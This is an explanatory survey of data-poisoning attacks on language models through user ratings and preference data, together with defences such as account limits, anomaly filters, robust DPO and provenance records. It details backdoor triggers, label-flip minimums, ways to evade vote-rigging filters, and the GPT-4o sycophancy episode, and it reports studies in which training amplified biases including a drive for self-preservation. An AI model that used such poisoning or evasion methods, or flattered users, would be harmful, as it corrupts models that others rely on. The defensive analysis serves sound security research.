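In Rando and Tramèr's experiment, poisoning 0.5% of the comparisons was enough to corrupt the reward model, but corrupting the chat model took 5%. This is probably because training has a second stage, PPO, which DPO does not have. If the chat model rarely writes harmful answers during that stage, the corrupted reward model has few opportunities to reinforce them.

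In *Is Poisoning a Real Threat to DPO?*, Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) planted the same type of backdoor with DPO, using the same Anthropic data. They report that poisoning 0.5% of the comparisons was enough, compared with the 4% or more that PPO required. They suspect that PPO is more robust because its pipeline has two stages.

Their detailed results weaken the contrast. They picked poisoned comparisons in two ways, at random and by a score that finds the examples with the most influence on DPO. GPT-4 then rated how harmful the answers of the poisoned Llama 2 7B were, from 1 to 5:

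| Comparisons poisoned | Picked at random | Picked by influence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2.30 | 2.28 |
| 0.5% | 2.26 | 3.42 |
| 1% | 2.20 | 3.46 |
| 4% | 3.43 | 4.24 |
| 5% | 2.93 | 4.32 |

When the attacker picked examples at random, it took about 4% poison to affect DPO as much as 0.5% did when the attacker picked influential examples. The 4% figure is close to what PPO needed, so much of DPO's apparent weakness comes from how the attacker chose the examples. To compute the influence score, the attacker must first train a clean model on the full dataset, which an ordinary rater couldn't do. Pathmanathan and colleagues note, however, that choosing the most clear-cut examples had not helped against PPO.

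The amount of training also differs. The models rated in the table trained on the data five times, while Rando and Tramèr usually ran PPO for one pass and found that a second pass strengthened the attack. Pathmanathan and colleagues took the PPO figures from that earlier study and did not run PPO themselves. A fair test would use the same poisoned data and a similar amount of training for both methods.

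Other experiments suggest that reward models offer no general protection against poisoned feedback. In Wu and colleagues' experiment, the target answer was rare at the start, yet flipping 1% of the labels made the model choose it 93% of the time. RankPoison changed the length of a model's answers through PPO, but every answer has a length, so the reward model always had longer answers to favour.

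Baumgärtner and colleagues offer the best evidence on when the second stage helps. In their experiments, the attack always worked if the model produced the wanted mention in more than 5.3% of its answers before the reward model was used. They infer that an attacker who can poison only the reward model would probably fail on subjects the model seldom mentions. A clean reward model rarely picked the poisoned model's planted answers until they were in the majority, so they recommend taking the data for the two stages from different sources.

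A reward model is thus a partial barrier, and a weak one against mistakes that the chatbot already makes.

### The fewest flips that could work

An experiment shows how much poisoned feedback one method needed, but a better method might need less. In two recent papers, researchers therefore look for a mathematical minimum.

*Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment* (Kusaka, Saito and colleagues, 2026) considers a rater who can flip labels but can't change the answers. A reward model turns each answer into a list of numbers, its *features*, and scores the answer with a weighted sum of them, so two different sets of flips can produce exactly the same reward model.

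Suppose a reward model has a single feature, length. Raters compare eleven pairs of answers and prefer the shorter answer each time. The two answers differ by 10 words in ten of the pairs and by 100 words in the eleventh. Flipping the eleventh label changes the reward model exactly as much as flipping the other ten together, so an attacker can flip one label instead of ten.

The general problem has the same form. Let $\Phi$ be a table with one column per comparison, listing how the features of the two answers differ. Let $d$ list the changes to the labels that the attacker originally planned, and let $\zeta$ be a cheaper replacement. The attacker looks for

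$$\min_{\zeta} \sum_i |\zeta_i| \quad \text{such that} \quad \Phi\zeta = \Phi d,$$

with the limit that each label can move only between its two possible values. The condition $\Phi\zeta = \Phi d$ guarantees the same reward model. Kusaka and colleagues prove that the cost can't fall below

$$\frac{\|Pd\|_2^2}{\|Pd\|_\infty},$$

where $Pd$ is the part of the plan that affects the reward model. The numerator is the sum of its squared entries, and the denominator is its largest entry, ignoring signs. In the example with eleven comparisons, the formula gives exactly one flip.

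The savings depend on redundancy in the data, and in tests with artificial data they appeared once there were about five times as many comparisons as features. A large dataset can therefore help the attacker because it contains more ways to produce the same change.

The reduction in label flips was smaller in practice. Kusaka and colleagues applied their method to RankPoison attacks that originally flipped 5% of the labels, then trained three models with DPO. The method removed 8% to 30% of the flips, depending on the model and dataset, so an attacker would still have to change 3.5% to 4.6% of the labels. On the dataset with the largest reduction, the attack also became less effective, and for one model the increase in answer length fell by half.

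The gap exists partly because the proof assumes fixed features, while real training changes them. It also assumes the attacker can see the whole dataset and adjust the probability of each label smoothly. Kusaka and colleagues acknowledge that these assumptions are idealised.

Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, derive a minimum for DPO, also for a simplified model with fixed features. Training stops when the pulls of all the comparisons balance. To make it stop at the attacker's preferred model instead, the flips must cancel the total pull of the honest data at that point, written $g^\dagger$. In this simplified model, one flip changes the total by at most $2\beta$, where $\beta$ is the same constant as in the DPO loss. The attacker therefore needs at least

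$$\text{number of flips} \ge \frac{\|g^\dagger\|_2}{2\beta}.$$

If the honest data pull with a strength of 20 and $\beta$ is 0.1, an attack needs at least 100 flips. It may need many more, or be impossible, because the attacker can flip labels only on comparisons already in the dataset. For example, the attack is impossible if none of those comparisons concerns the museum.

Yang and colleagues point out that a smaller $\beta$ makes each flip weaker. In experiments, Pathmanathan and colleagues found that a smaller $\beta$ made models easier to poison, because it let them move further from their starting point. The two findings are compatible because the formula treats $g^\dagger$ as fixed, but changing $\beta$ also changes $g^\dagger$.

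The proof by Nika and colleagues (2025) concerns attackers who add comparisons instead of flipping labels. According to Yang and colleagues, the number of comparisons they must add grows in proportion to the size of the original dataset.

These results are compatible with experiments in which 0.3% or 0.5% was enough, because the attackers want different things. The proofs by Nika and by Yang concern an attacker who wants to steer the model towards a target policy covering all prompts, against the evidence of the honest data. Someone who plants a backdoor wants to change only the answers to prompts with a secret word, about which the honest data contain no evidence. Pathmanathan and colleagues saw the same difference in practice. Without a trigger, they had to poison about 25% of the comparisons to make a model generally harmful, even when they picked the most influential ones.

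How much poisoned feedback an attacker needs also depends on the kind of access they have. Flipping a label replaces an honest comparison with a false one, while adding a false comparison leaves all the honest ones in place to counteract it.

### Share or absolute number

A large product's size protects it well only if an attacker must poison a certain share of its ratings. At 1%, an attacker would need 10,000 out of a million ratings, but if a few hundred are enough regardless of the total, size offers no protection.

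For pretraining, when a model learns from enormous amounts of text, there is good evidence that the number of poisoned documents matters more than their share of the data. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) planted a backdoor that made models produce gibberish. About 250 poisoned documents were enough for models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, although the largest trained on more than 20 times as much text as the smallest. The researchers found a similar pattern when they fine-tuned models on example answers.

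Neither experiment used ratings or comparisons, so the result may not apply to preference data. Honest documents rarely contain the trigger, so they do little to contradict the backdoor, but honest ratings of answers to a popular question would directly contradict a false answer.

The experiments on preference data give a mixed picture:

| Experiment | Poisoned comparisons | Share | Effect on the chat model |
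|---|---|---|---|
| Pathmanathan and colleagues, influential picks | about 212 | 0.5% | Harmful answers after the trigger |
| Rando and Tramèr | about 212 | 0.5% | No working backdoor |
| Wu and colleagues | about 300 | 1% | Target answer chosen 93% of the time |
| Rando and Tramèr | about 2,100 | 5% | Harmful answers after the secret word |
| Baumgärtner and colleagues, smaller dataset | 2,000 | 4.6% | At least 95% of answers contain the praise, for 6 of 6 subjects |
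| Baumgärtner and colleagues, larger dataset | 3,500 | 1% | The same, for 4 of 6 subjects |
| Wang and colleagues | about 16,500 | 5% | Longer answers in 73% of comparisons |

The two rows for *Best-of-Venom* are the most informative pair. The larger dataset had about eight times as many honest comparisons, but the attack remained effective with less than twice as much poisoned data. This suggests the attack's success doesn't depend only on the share of data that is poisoned, though the two datasets also differ in content.

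Rando and Tramèr suggest that the share of poisoned data matters more than the number of poisoned prompts the model sees. Two passes over data with 3% poison exposed the model to more poisoned prompts than one pass over data with 5%, yet produced a weaker backdoor. But a second pass also repeats the honest comparisons, and the result doesn't show what would happen with a larger dataset.

In most of the other experiments, the dataset stayed the same size, so the share and the number rose together and the results can't separate their effects. Hilel and colleagues varied the two independently, but only with small sets of ordinary ratings on unrelated subjects.

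The formula from Yang and colleagues suggests that the amount of poisoned feedback an attacker needs depends on the subject. If every honest comparison appeared twice, the influence of the honest data would roughly double, and so would the minimum number of flips. For a question that many people rate, the attacker would therefore need to poison a certain share of the ratings. But honest ratings about cooking do little to counter a false claim about a museum, so adding more of them should offer much less protection. For obscure subjects, a fixed number of poisoned ratings might be enough.

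This is an inference from a simplified model. No experiment has yet shown for preference data what Souly and colleagues showed for pretraining data. Researchers could test it by holding the number of poisoned ratings constant and adding hundreds of thousands of honest ones, first on other subjects and then on the targeted one.

### Real incidents

All of these experiments used research datasets and models the researchers trained themselves. None documents a case of someone deliberately poisoning a deployed language model through its ratings.

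A lack of public reports of poisoned feedback would not prove much. Outsiders see a chatbot's answers, but only the company sees the ratings and knows which it used for training. A false answer could come from poisoned feedback, but it could also come from a web page in the training data or an ordinary error.

Ratings can make a deployed model worse even without an attacker. OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update that flattered users, and believed that the extra signal from thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had contributed to the flattery.

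People were abusing feedback buttons before chatbots became popular. Gmail's spam filter learns from users' reports that a message is not spam. Elie Bursztein, who led Google's anti-abuse research, wrote in *Attacks against machine learning* (2018) that spammers regularly reported huge amounts of spam as legitimate mail. He counted at least four large-scale attempts to mislead the filter between late November 2017 and early 2018. Spammers can write the messages they report, so they have more control over those messages than a chatbot user has over the answers they rate.

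## Why manipulated ratings are hard to detect

A thumbs-up given to mislead a model looks the same in the log as one that an honest user gives a false answer by mistake, and the interface allows both. The harm is also hard to notice because it is confined to one subject and appears only after a later update. Filters and account limits make an attack harder, but published tests do not show that any of them would stop a few people who target one obscure fact.

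### Honest raters disagree

A developer who asks a second person to judge the same answers may still have trouble spotting false ratings, because honest people often disagree. In *TaP* (2025), a study of automatically generated preference data, human raters compared 300 pairs of answers and agreed with each other a little under 80% of the time. At that rate, second opinions on 20,000 comparisons would produce about 4,000 honest disagreements, far more than an attacker with 200 poisoned ratings could add.

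People don't always agree with themselves either. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged the same pairs of answers again after three days, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 68% of 75 comparisons. When they had first called one answer only slightly better, they repeated the choice in 17 of 29 cases, not much more than the half expected by chance.

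Many disagreements between raters aren't errors. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) traces them to personal taste and to different views on how long an answer should be, how it should be laid out, and whether the model should have refused. A filter that removes unusual ratings would therefore also remove some minority opinions. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) cites earlier research in which majority voting under-represented some demographic groups.

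Raters should agree more about a museum's opening year than about style if they know the year. Few users know it, and those who don't may give a thumbs-up because the answer is clear and polite.

Developers can also look for raters who contradict themselves. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, removed the least consistent raters from public datasets. This reversed the majority's verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts, so filtering this way can change what a model learns even when nobody is attacking it. The filter would also miss the museum attacker, who praises the same wrong year every time and would look unusually consistent.

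### A poisoned rating breaks no rule

The museum attacker has a valid account, asks a permitted question and rates an answer the model really wrote. A visitor who believed the wrong year would leave the same record. Any evidence of manipulation has to come from patterns across ratings, such as a shared subject, a shared account or a burst of activity within a few hours.

*Leaderboard Hacking* (Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) shows how much someone can shift a ranking with votes that are individually honest. The researchers used more than 100,000 votes from Chatbot Arena (now LMArena), a website that publicly ranks models based on people's votes between answers from two unnamed models. To these they added up to 10,000 copies of real votes on prompts in Hungarian, a language in which one model, Reka Core, did well. Reka Core rose from 33rd place to 18th. Some other models moved after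 as few as 500 added votes on prompts that favoured them.

The attacker manipulated the feedback only through the choice of prompts. Every copied vote was someone's genuine preference, so checking the votes one at a time would reveal nothing false.

### The damage is narrow and appears late

If one question in a 10,000-question benchmark concerns the museum, a wrong answer lowers the model's score by 0.01 percentage points, too little for anyone to notice. Most benchmarks would not ask about the museum at all, and the poisoned models in Hilel and colleagues' experiments kept their general exam scores. Asking when the museum opened would expose the error, but the developer would have to know in advance to test that fact.

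The delay between the rating and its effect also hides the attack. The attacker's clicks don't change the model in use, so other users who ask about the museum still get the right year. They get the wrong year only after a later model has been trained on the batch, which can take hours at Cursor and months at companies that release models less often. By then, the new version usually contains many other changes that could explain the error.

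### Most flagged ratings are honest

Even an accurate filter produces mostly false alarms when poisoned ratings are rare. Take a batch of 20,000 ratings, of which 200 are poisoned, and a filter that catches 90% of the poisoned ones and wrongly flags 5% of the honest ones. It flags 180 poisoned ratings and 990 honest ones, so the share of its flags that are right is

$$\frac{0.9 \times 200}{0.9 \times 200 + 0.05 \times 19{,}800} = \frac{180}{1{,}170} \approx 15\%.$$

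The filter's error rate on honest ratings matters most, because there are 99 honest ratings for every poisoned one:

| Poisoned ratings caught | Honest ratings wrongly flagged | True alarms | False alarms | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5% | 180 | 990 | 15% |
| 90% | 1% | 180 | 198 | 48% |
| 90% | 0.1% | 180 | about 20 | 90% |
| 20% | 5% | 40 | 990 | 4% |

In a batch of a million ratings with the same 200 poisoned ones, the first filter would wrongly flag about 50,000 genuine ratings, and fewer than 1 in 250 of the flagged ratings would be poisoned.

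The harm from false flags depends on how the developer uses them. Banning everyone who submitted the 1,170 flagged ratings would punish mostly innocent users. Excluding those ratings from training would remove only 5% of the honest data and cut the poisoned share from 1% to about 0.1%, so a filter too inaccurate to reliably identify attackers can still protect the model.

The calculation assumes that the filter's mistakes are spread evenly. Honest ratings about the museum resemble the poisoned ones more than ratings about cooking do, so the filter may remove many of the ratings that would have contradicted the false year.

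A second check on the flagged ratings would help if it tested something different, such as whether the rated answer is true. With the same error rates, it would still flag 162 of the 180 poisoned ratings and about 50 of the 990 honest ones, so 77% of the remaining flags would be correct. Two filters that both detect unusual clicks would tend to make the same mistakes, so the improvement would be smaller.

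### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI released a GPT-4o update that flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. User ratings helped this harmful change get through OpenAI's tests, and the company's two accounts of the episode mention no attacker.

In its first account, OpenAI said it had given too much weight to short-term feedback and too little to how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. Its second account, published on May 2, said the update combined several changes, including an extra reward signal from thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, changes to the model's memory of users, and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial when tested separately. OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. It also thinks the ratings probably amplified the problem, because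 users sometimes favour agreeable answers.

Before the release, OpenAI's automated tests of the model's behaviour generally looked good, and a small group of users who tried the new version in a live comparison seemed to like it. Some expert testers reported that the model "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style than about flattery, which nobody had told them to look for. OpenAI had no release test that measured flattery either. It chose the favourable numbers over the testers' impressions and released the update.

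The live comparison was a weak check on the new reward signal because OpenAI also judges such comparisons partly by thumbs ratings. A model that has learned to earn thumbs-up ratings should do well on a test that counts them, even if its answers have not improved.

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday, the company could see something was wrong, and late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

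OpenAI caught ChatGPT's flattery within days, partly because flattery can appear in a conversation on any subject and ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users. A wrong opening year for a museum would reach only the people who asked about that museum, and most of them would have no reason to doubt it. OpenAI has since added tests for flattery and says that testers' concerns can now block a release even when the metrics look good. Those changes should help catch broad shifts in behaviour, but a tester would notice the wrong year only by asking about it and knowing the answer.

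### Honest ratings can strengthen a model's own bias

Ratings can spread an unwanted behaviour even when every rater is honest and careful. *Alignment Tampering* (Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee, 2026) showed this with a model whose better answers also carried a bias. A rating records which answer someone preferred but not why, so training can reward the bias along with the quality.

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B, an open model, to write two kinds of answer whenever a prompt contained a certain common phrase. About half the time it wrote a helpful answer that mentioned "AI", whether or not the subject called for it, and the rest of the time it wrote a poor answer that didn't. GPT-4.1 stood in for the raters and ranked four answers to each of 5,120 prompts by helpfulness and harmlessness. When two answers were otherwise similar, it ranked the one without "AI" higher 79.4% of the time.

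GPT-4.1's rankings still favoured the keyword "AI". In 41.21% of the resulting pairs, only the preferred answer contained it, while in 0.12% only the rejected answer did. Human raters who followed the same procedure produced similar figures, 36.05% and 1.31%. Training on GPT-4.1's rankings with either PPO or DPO raised the share of answers that mentioned "AI" from 19.4% to almost 100%.

The same ratings affected models that had no such habit. Hahm and colleagues trained two ordinary models with PPO, using reward models built from these ratings. The share of answers mentioning "AI" rose from 10% to 21.4% in one model and from 11% to 15% in the other. They also tested nine more serious biases, including sexism, promotion of Coca-Cola and a drive for self-preservation, and all nine became more common when a reward model picked the best of several answers.

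Removing suspicious raters would not help here, because none of the raters did anything wrong. Hahm and colleagues tried to detect the problem by checking whether a model's answers to one prompt fell into two distinct groups with different rewards. Their detector had a false positive rate of 56%, too high for practical use. Retraining the reward model on fresh answers largely suppressed the bias by the fifth round, but the answers improved more slowly.

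The experiment depends on a link between quality and bias that Hahm and colleagues built in deliberately. When they made the biased answers no better than the others, the bias didn't grow, but even a slight advantage in quality increased it. They leave open whether such links arise in normal training.

### Account limits and identity checks

The most detailed tests of defences against dishonest raters come from Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by user votes. The researchers measured changes in that ranking, not in a model's answers. Dishonest voters there also have to work out which model wrote which answer, a step that someone poisoning a chatbot's feedback can skip because the product uses a known model.

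Huang, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, simulated such attacks on about 1.7 million real votes. Moving a model up or down by one place took fewer than 1,000 false votes in most cases. The site's operators told them that they knew of no actual attempt. The researchers estimate an attacker's costs as

$$\left\lceil \frac{N}{m} \right\rceil c_{\text{account}} + N\,c_{\text{action}} + c_{\text{detector}},$$

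where $N$ is the number of actions the attack needs, $m$ is the number the site allows per account, and the three $c$ terms are the prices of an account, an action and the software that recognises the models. The brackets around $N/m$ mean that the attacker must round up to whole accounts. Without any limits, one account is enough, and the software, at about $440, is nearly the whole cost.

Per-account limits work well against vote rigging because the attacker needs many interactions. In the simulation, lifting a model from fifth place to first took 3,127 votes but 206,000 interactions, since the site picks the models at random and the target seldom appears. With a limit of 100 actions per account, the attacker would need 2,060 accounts. Under the same limit, an attacker submitting 200 poisoned ratings about a museum would need only two accounts.

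Identity checks make each account more expensive by tying it to something harder to obtain in bulk, such as a phone number. Huang and colleagues consider this the most effective way to raise the price, but they calculate costs and do not measure how many attacks the checks would prevent. The checks depend on attackers being unable to recruit real people easily. Fleisig and colleagues also recommend verified logins, but warn that rigging remains hard to detect if a group shares the work or each member manipulates only some votes. A corrupt paid rater would also pass an identity check.

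### Anomaly filters

A developer can also look for accounts whose ratings differ from normal behaviour. Huang and colleagues estimate how likely an honest user is to cast each vote in an account's history, then multiply these probabilities to get the likelihood $L$ of the whole history. The test statistic is

$$T = -2\ln L,$$

which is larger for less likely histories. They compare it with simulated honest users and flag the account if fewer than 1% of them have a history at least as unlikely. By design, the test therefore also flags about 1% of honest users. A site with a million honest users would wrongly flag 10,000.

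Huang and colleagues' test for manipulated votes assumes that the developer knows how honest people vote and that the attacker doesn't. It caught attackers who voted at random when their favoured model didn't appear, but those who copied the site's public ranking in those cases easily avoided detection. Huang and colleagues could catch these attackers too by publishing a slightly falsified ranking, but that would mislead everyone else who read it.

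*Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2025) tested this filter against a more efficient attack, which also uses votes between other models to help the target. The filter initially detected the attack, but when the attackers cast about 20% of their votes normally, the detection rate dropped to 20% and they lost less than 15% of their ranking gain. The last row of the table of false alarms shows how such a low detection rate can affect a filter.

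Unlike Chatbot Arena, chatbot companies don't publish everyone's ratings for an attacker to copy, but the museum attacker may not need to copy any. Suppose honest users give a thumbs-up in 70% of their ratings, and the filter considers only whether each rating is up or down. An account that gives only thumbs-ups then has the most likely history possible, so the filter would never flag it. A filter that also considered the subject would need data on how honest people rate answers about the museum, and there would be almost none for an obscure subject.

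Min and colleagues also tried simpler filters. One suspended users who repeatedly cast the same passive vote, such as an abstention. Even with a threshold of 100 repetitions, it removed 80% of the gain from an attack that used this tactic, but attackers could evade it by varying those votes. Another filter discarded votes for a model that, judging by past results, had less than a 30% chance of winning. The two strongest attacks still raised their target by six and seven places, compared with ten and nine under the filter's most lenient setting.

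That filter assumes that false votes are surprising. A chatbot company could build a similar one by discarding ratings to which its reward model assigns a very low probability. It would miss poisoned ratings on subjects where the reward model doesn't strongly favor either answer, which probably include most obscure dates. It could also discard honest ratings that correct the reward model's mistakes.

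Grouping ratings by subject is more promising against a coordinated attack than checking accounts individually, because 200 new ratings about one small museum would stand out even if no single account did. Fleisig and colleagues propose grouping similar prompts and giving each group equal weight, so that a large number of Hungarian prompts can't dominate a ranking, but they did not test how well this works. In preference tuning, equal weights could increase the effect of poisoning, since a small group of poisoned ratings would count as much as a large group of honest ratings about cooking. Capping each group's influence would avoid this. Meta's removal of near-duplicate prompts might already act as such a cap if the attacker kept asking the same question, though it would work less well if the wording varied.

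### Trusted comparisons

Another defence is to have carefully chosen raters judge a separate set of answers, then check the reward model or the new chat model against their judgements. This assumes that these raters are honest and know the right answers, and that the attacker can't influence which questions they see.

The trusted set must also cover the targeted subject. If one prompt in 100,000 concerns the museum, a random sample of 10,000 prompts has only about a 10% chance of including one. A developer could improve the odds by choosing prompts from subjects that suddenly received many ratings in the latest batch. An expert who checked the museum's opening year would then have a good chance of exposing the attack, but none of the studies described here has measured the benefit.

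A reward model that the attacker hasn't influenced can help, as it did against the planted propaganda in Baumgärtner and colleagues' experiments, but its protection is limited. Hahm and colleagues used four independent reward models to pick the best of several answers. Each model scored answers without the keyword higher when the content was otherwise similar. The keyword still became more common because the answers that contained it were better in other ways. An otherwise excellent answer with a false date could be chosen for the same reason.

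### Training methods that tolerate false labels

Developers can also train models in a way that limits the harm a small number of ratings can do, without identifying the attacker. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* does this for DPO by removing the comparisons that would do the most damage if someone had reversed them.

The method relies on the same kind of simplified model as the minimum-flip proofs, in which each answer has a fixed list of features. If $v_i$ is the difference between the features of the two answers in comparison $i$, reversing that comparison shifts its pull on the model by exactly $\beta v_i$. The developer can therefore calculate the greatest harm each comparison could do,

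$$s_i = \beta \lVert v_i \rVert_2,$$

without knowing which labels are false. The developer assumes that the attacker reversed at most $K$ labels and removes the $K$ comparisons with the highest scores. A gentler version keeps them but gives them less weight.

The researchers, Yang, Xu and Lai, prove a limit on how far the remaining attack and the defence together can shift training away from clean DPO. For $N$ comparisons, let $S$ be the sum of the removed scores and $\delta$ the highest remaining score. The average pull of the data can change by at most

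$$\frac{S + K\delta}{N} + \frac{K\delta}{N-K}.$$

The left-hand fraction covers the loss of honest data, and the right-hand one covers false labels that the method failed to remove. With 20,000 comparisons, 200 possible flips, removed scores that average 1.5 and a highest remaining score of 1, the limit is about 0.035. Without any defence, 200 flips can change the average pull by at most $S/N$, or 0.015. The limit with the defence is always larger, because it contains $S/N$ plus other terms. The proof therefore doesn't establish that the defence helps. The true loss from removing data may be much smaller than its limit, so the evidence for the method has to come from experiments.

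Yang and colleagues tested a method for removing manipulated comparisons on 160,000 comparisons from the Stanford Human Preferences dataset. They reversed 30% of the labels, which they describe as a severe stress test, and measured how far each model's choices diverged from those of a model trained on clean data, with zero meaning no difference. When the attacker reversed the comparisons with the highest scores, removing them cut the divergence from 0.155 to 0.018. The gain was much smaller against an attack that aimed for a particular target model. A standard penalty for moving too far from the starting model left a divergence of 0.1296, and adding the removal step reduced it to 0.1176.

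Yang and colleagues tested this defence against lower proportions of false labels on three datasets and found that the error it introduced could exceed the effect of the attack. The developer must also guess $K$. A guess that is too low invalidates the guarantee, and one that is too high makes the defence remove more honest data.

The method would be a poor match for the museum attack even with the right guess, because it covers reversed comparisons, not thumbs-ups added to single answers. If the developer paired the answers, the true and false versions might differ only in the year, and their features would probably be very similar. The comparison would then get a low score, and the method would keep it.

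## What to record about each rating and each training run

If the filters miss the museum attack, the developer may first hear of it when someone complains that the chatbot gives the wrong opening year. By then, the false ratings may be months old and mixed with thousands of others. The developer can find out which models were trained on them only if its systems recorded what happened to each rating at the time.

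In their white paper *Securing the AI Software Supply Chain*, Chaudhuri, Dasgupta and colleagues (2024) explain how Google extends to AI the methods it uses to protect ordinary software from tampering. They warn that a human rater could maliciously encourage incorrect answers, and write that provenance records let a company detect the impact of such manipulation once the manipulation is discovered.

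This claim is about investigation after discovery. An honest mistake would leave the same record as the museum attacker's thumbs-up, so something else, such as a complaint, has to raise suspicion. In *Our Approach to Protecting AI Training Data*, a follow-up Google published in 2025, Novak, Deutscher and colleagues likewise describe lineage as showing what has already happened, and they rely on other controls to keep unsuitable data out of an expensive training run.

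Since 2024, Google and others have built parts of what the white paper proposed, mainly for whole models. Google (2025) released the first stable version of a library for signing models, which lets users check that nobody has altered a model since its developer signed it. Signed datasets remained a future goal, and OpenSSF (2025), a foundation for open-source security, still planned to add training-data sources to its signing format. In a conference talk, Maruseac (2025), of Google's open-source security team, presented searching for every model trained on a poisoned dataset as a goal that developers were still working towards.

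The US NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025), written with American, Australian, New Zealand and British partner agencies, recommends provenance tracking to help identify the sources of maliciously modified data. The agencies include RLHF data among the datasets developers should sign, and say user feedback needs the same security as other training data.

### The record of one rating

Chaudhuri and colleagues list what Google records about a dataset, including its name, a unique version identifier, its dates, owner and location, and a description of what it contains. Those fields would identify the batch that contains the museum rating, but not the rating itself. A record for that one rating could look like this:

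| Field | Example | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Rating ID | R-20417 | Which rating do later lists refer to? |
| Account code | A-0931 | Did one account submit many of the suspicious ratings? |
| Time | March 3, 2026, 14:07 UTC | Did the ratings arrive in a burst? |
| Interface | Web chat, thumbs buttons | What did the user see and press? |
| Prompt | The whole conversation before the answer | Did the user steer the model towards the wrong year? |
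| Answer | The exact text | Which claim did the rating reward? |
| Model version | Chat-12 | Which model wrote the answer? |
| Rating | Thumbs-up | Did it push the model towards the claim or away from it? |
| Filter decisions | Passed privacy and safety checks; kept as one of 40 near-duplicates | Why did this rating reach training, and what did the filters remove? |
| Weight | 2 | How much did it count compared with other ratings? |
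| Batch | Batch 58 | Which training runs could have used it? |

The account code is a pseudonym that replaces the user's name or email address. If the model version is recorded, investigators could ask Chat-12 about the museum again to check whether it already made the mistake by itself.

The record of one conversation may need to list several model versions. *Dataset Signatures in Human-LLM Interactions and User Modeling* (2026) describes a collection of 135,634 votes from Chatbot Arena, where users could continue a conversation after voting. When they did, the site picked two new models and gave them the earlier messages as context. If the wrong year first appeared in one of those messages, the model the user rated may only have repeated it.

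The interface field matters most when users don't press a rating button. If RLinf's developers shortened their ten-second wait for a Tab press to five seconds, some acceptances would become rejections even though the programmers behaved the same way. The record should therefore contain both the original event and the rule that turned it into a rating.

Developers also need to keep some record of the ratings they discard. Suppose 40 accounts praise an answer that gives the wrong year, all in nearly the same words, and a filter keeps one rating and drops the other 39 as duplicates. The batch contains a single thumbs-up that looks like one visitor's mistake. Records of the 39 dropped ratings would reveal the campaign, even though those ratings never affected the model.

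Researchers have published rating data with much of this detail. In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), each scored answer has an ID that links it to a conversation and a participant. *Datasets for Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of public datasets, describes a collection from the Chinese question-and-answer site Zhihu in which each example contains two answers and users' votes determine which is more popular. Someone who has only those examples can't tell whether a few accounts supplied the deciding votes.

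### The record of one training run

A rating record leads only as far as the batch. To connect the batch to a model, the developer needs a second record for each training run:

| Field | Example | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | Chat-12 | Did the new model inherit the wrong year? |
| Batch | Batch 58, version 2 | Which ratings or prompts could the run use? |
| Reward model | Reward-9 | Which earlier ratings determined the scores? |
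| Code | The exact version of the training program | Did a bug or an extra filter change the data? |
| Settings | PPO, two passes over the data, learning rate, random seed | How strongly could the data change the model? |
| Resulting checkpoint | Chat-13, checkpoint 4 | Which model should investigators test? |
| Release decision | Passed all tests; released on March 20 | Why and when did users get this checkpoint? |

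The reward model needs its own run record. With PPO, the batch for the chat model may contain only prompts, because the reward model was already trained on the ratings. An investigator who searched that batch for the thumbs-up would find nothing and might wrongly conclude that it didn't affect Chat-13. The search has to continue from Chat-13 to Reward-9, and then to the batches that trained Reward-9. Meta also used classifiers trained on user signals to select training examples. Ratings can reach a chat model this way too, so a developer would have to record that route as well.

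The starting model matters because training usually continues from an earlier version. If Chat-12 learned the wrong year in February, Chat-13 may repeat it even though every rating in the March batch is honest. Without a record of the starting model, investigators could spend weeks searching the wrong batch.

*Attesting LLM Pipelines* (2026) proposes a longer list for training runs in general, adding the rules for sampling the data, the versions of important software libraries, the type of processor, and the run's start and end times. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (2026) adds the decisions that led to a release, such as safety thresholds and required benchmark scores. A developer that changes one of these thresholds may release a different checkpoint without changing any training data. Records of these decisions would be relevant to the museum attack if Chat-13 had two candidate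 checkpoints and the developer chose the one with the wrong year because it earned more thumbs-up ratings in a live test.

How much to record depends on what the developer wants to do later. A list of the ratings used in each run is enough to find the models that a rating reached, but repeating a run exactly also requires knowing their order. Abdullah X (2025), in *Unlearning at Scale*, recorded the order of the training examples, the random seed and learning rate for each small group of examples, the points at which the model's weights changed, and the software and hardware. With these records and a saved checkpoint, he could repeat training runs on single processors and get exactly the same model.

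In all four cases tested on a small model, removing some training examples and regrouping the rest gave a different result from keeping the original groups and giving the removed examples no weight, even though both runs learned from the same remaining examples. So although a list of ratings is enough to trace an attack, it doesn't define a unique model that the developer would have had without the attack.

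### How unrecorded changes break the lineage

The rating records and the run record can both be accurate and still not show which ratings the model was trained on, if the data changes after it is saved. Suppose a saved file contains 20,000 ratings, of which 200 (1%) are false ratings about the museum. The run record names this file, but the training program alters the data after loading it.

If the program draws 10,000 ratings at random, the model learns from about 100 of the false ones, and nobody can later say which. If it instead removes near-duplicates, the 200 might shrink to ten, and investigators working from the saved file would greatly overestimate the attack. If it gives ratings on rarely discussed subjects four times the usual weight, the false ratings' share of the total weight rises to

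$$\frac{4 \times 200}{4 \times 200 + 19{,}800} \approx 3.9\%.$$

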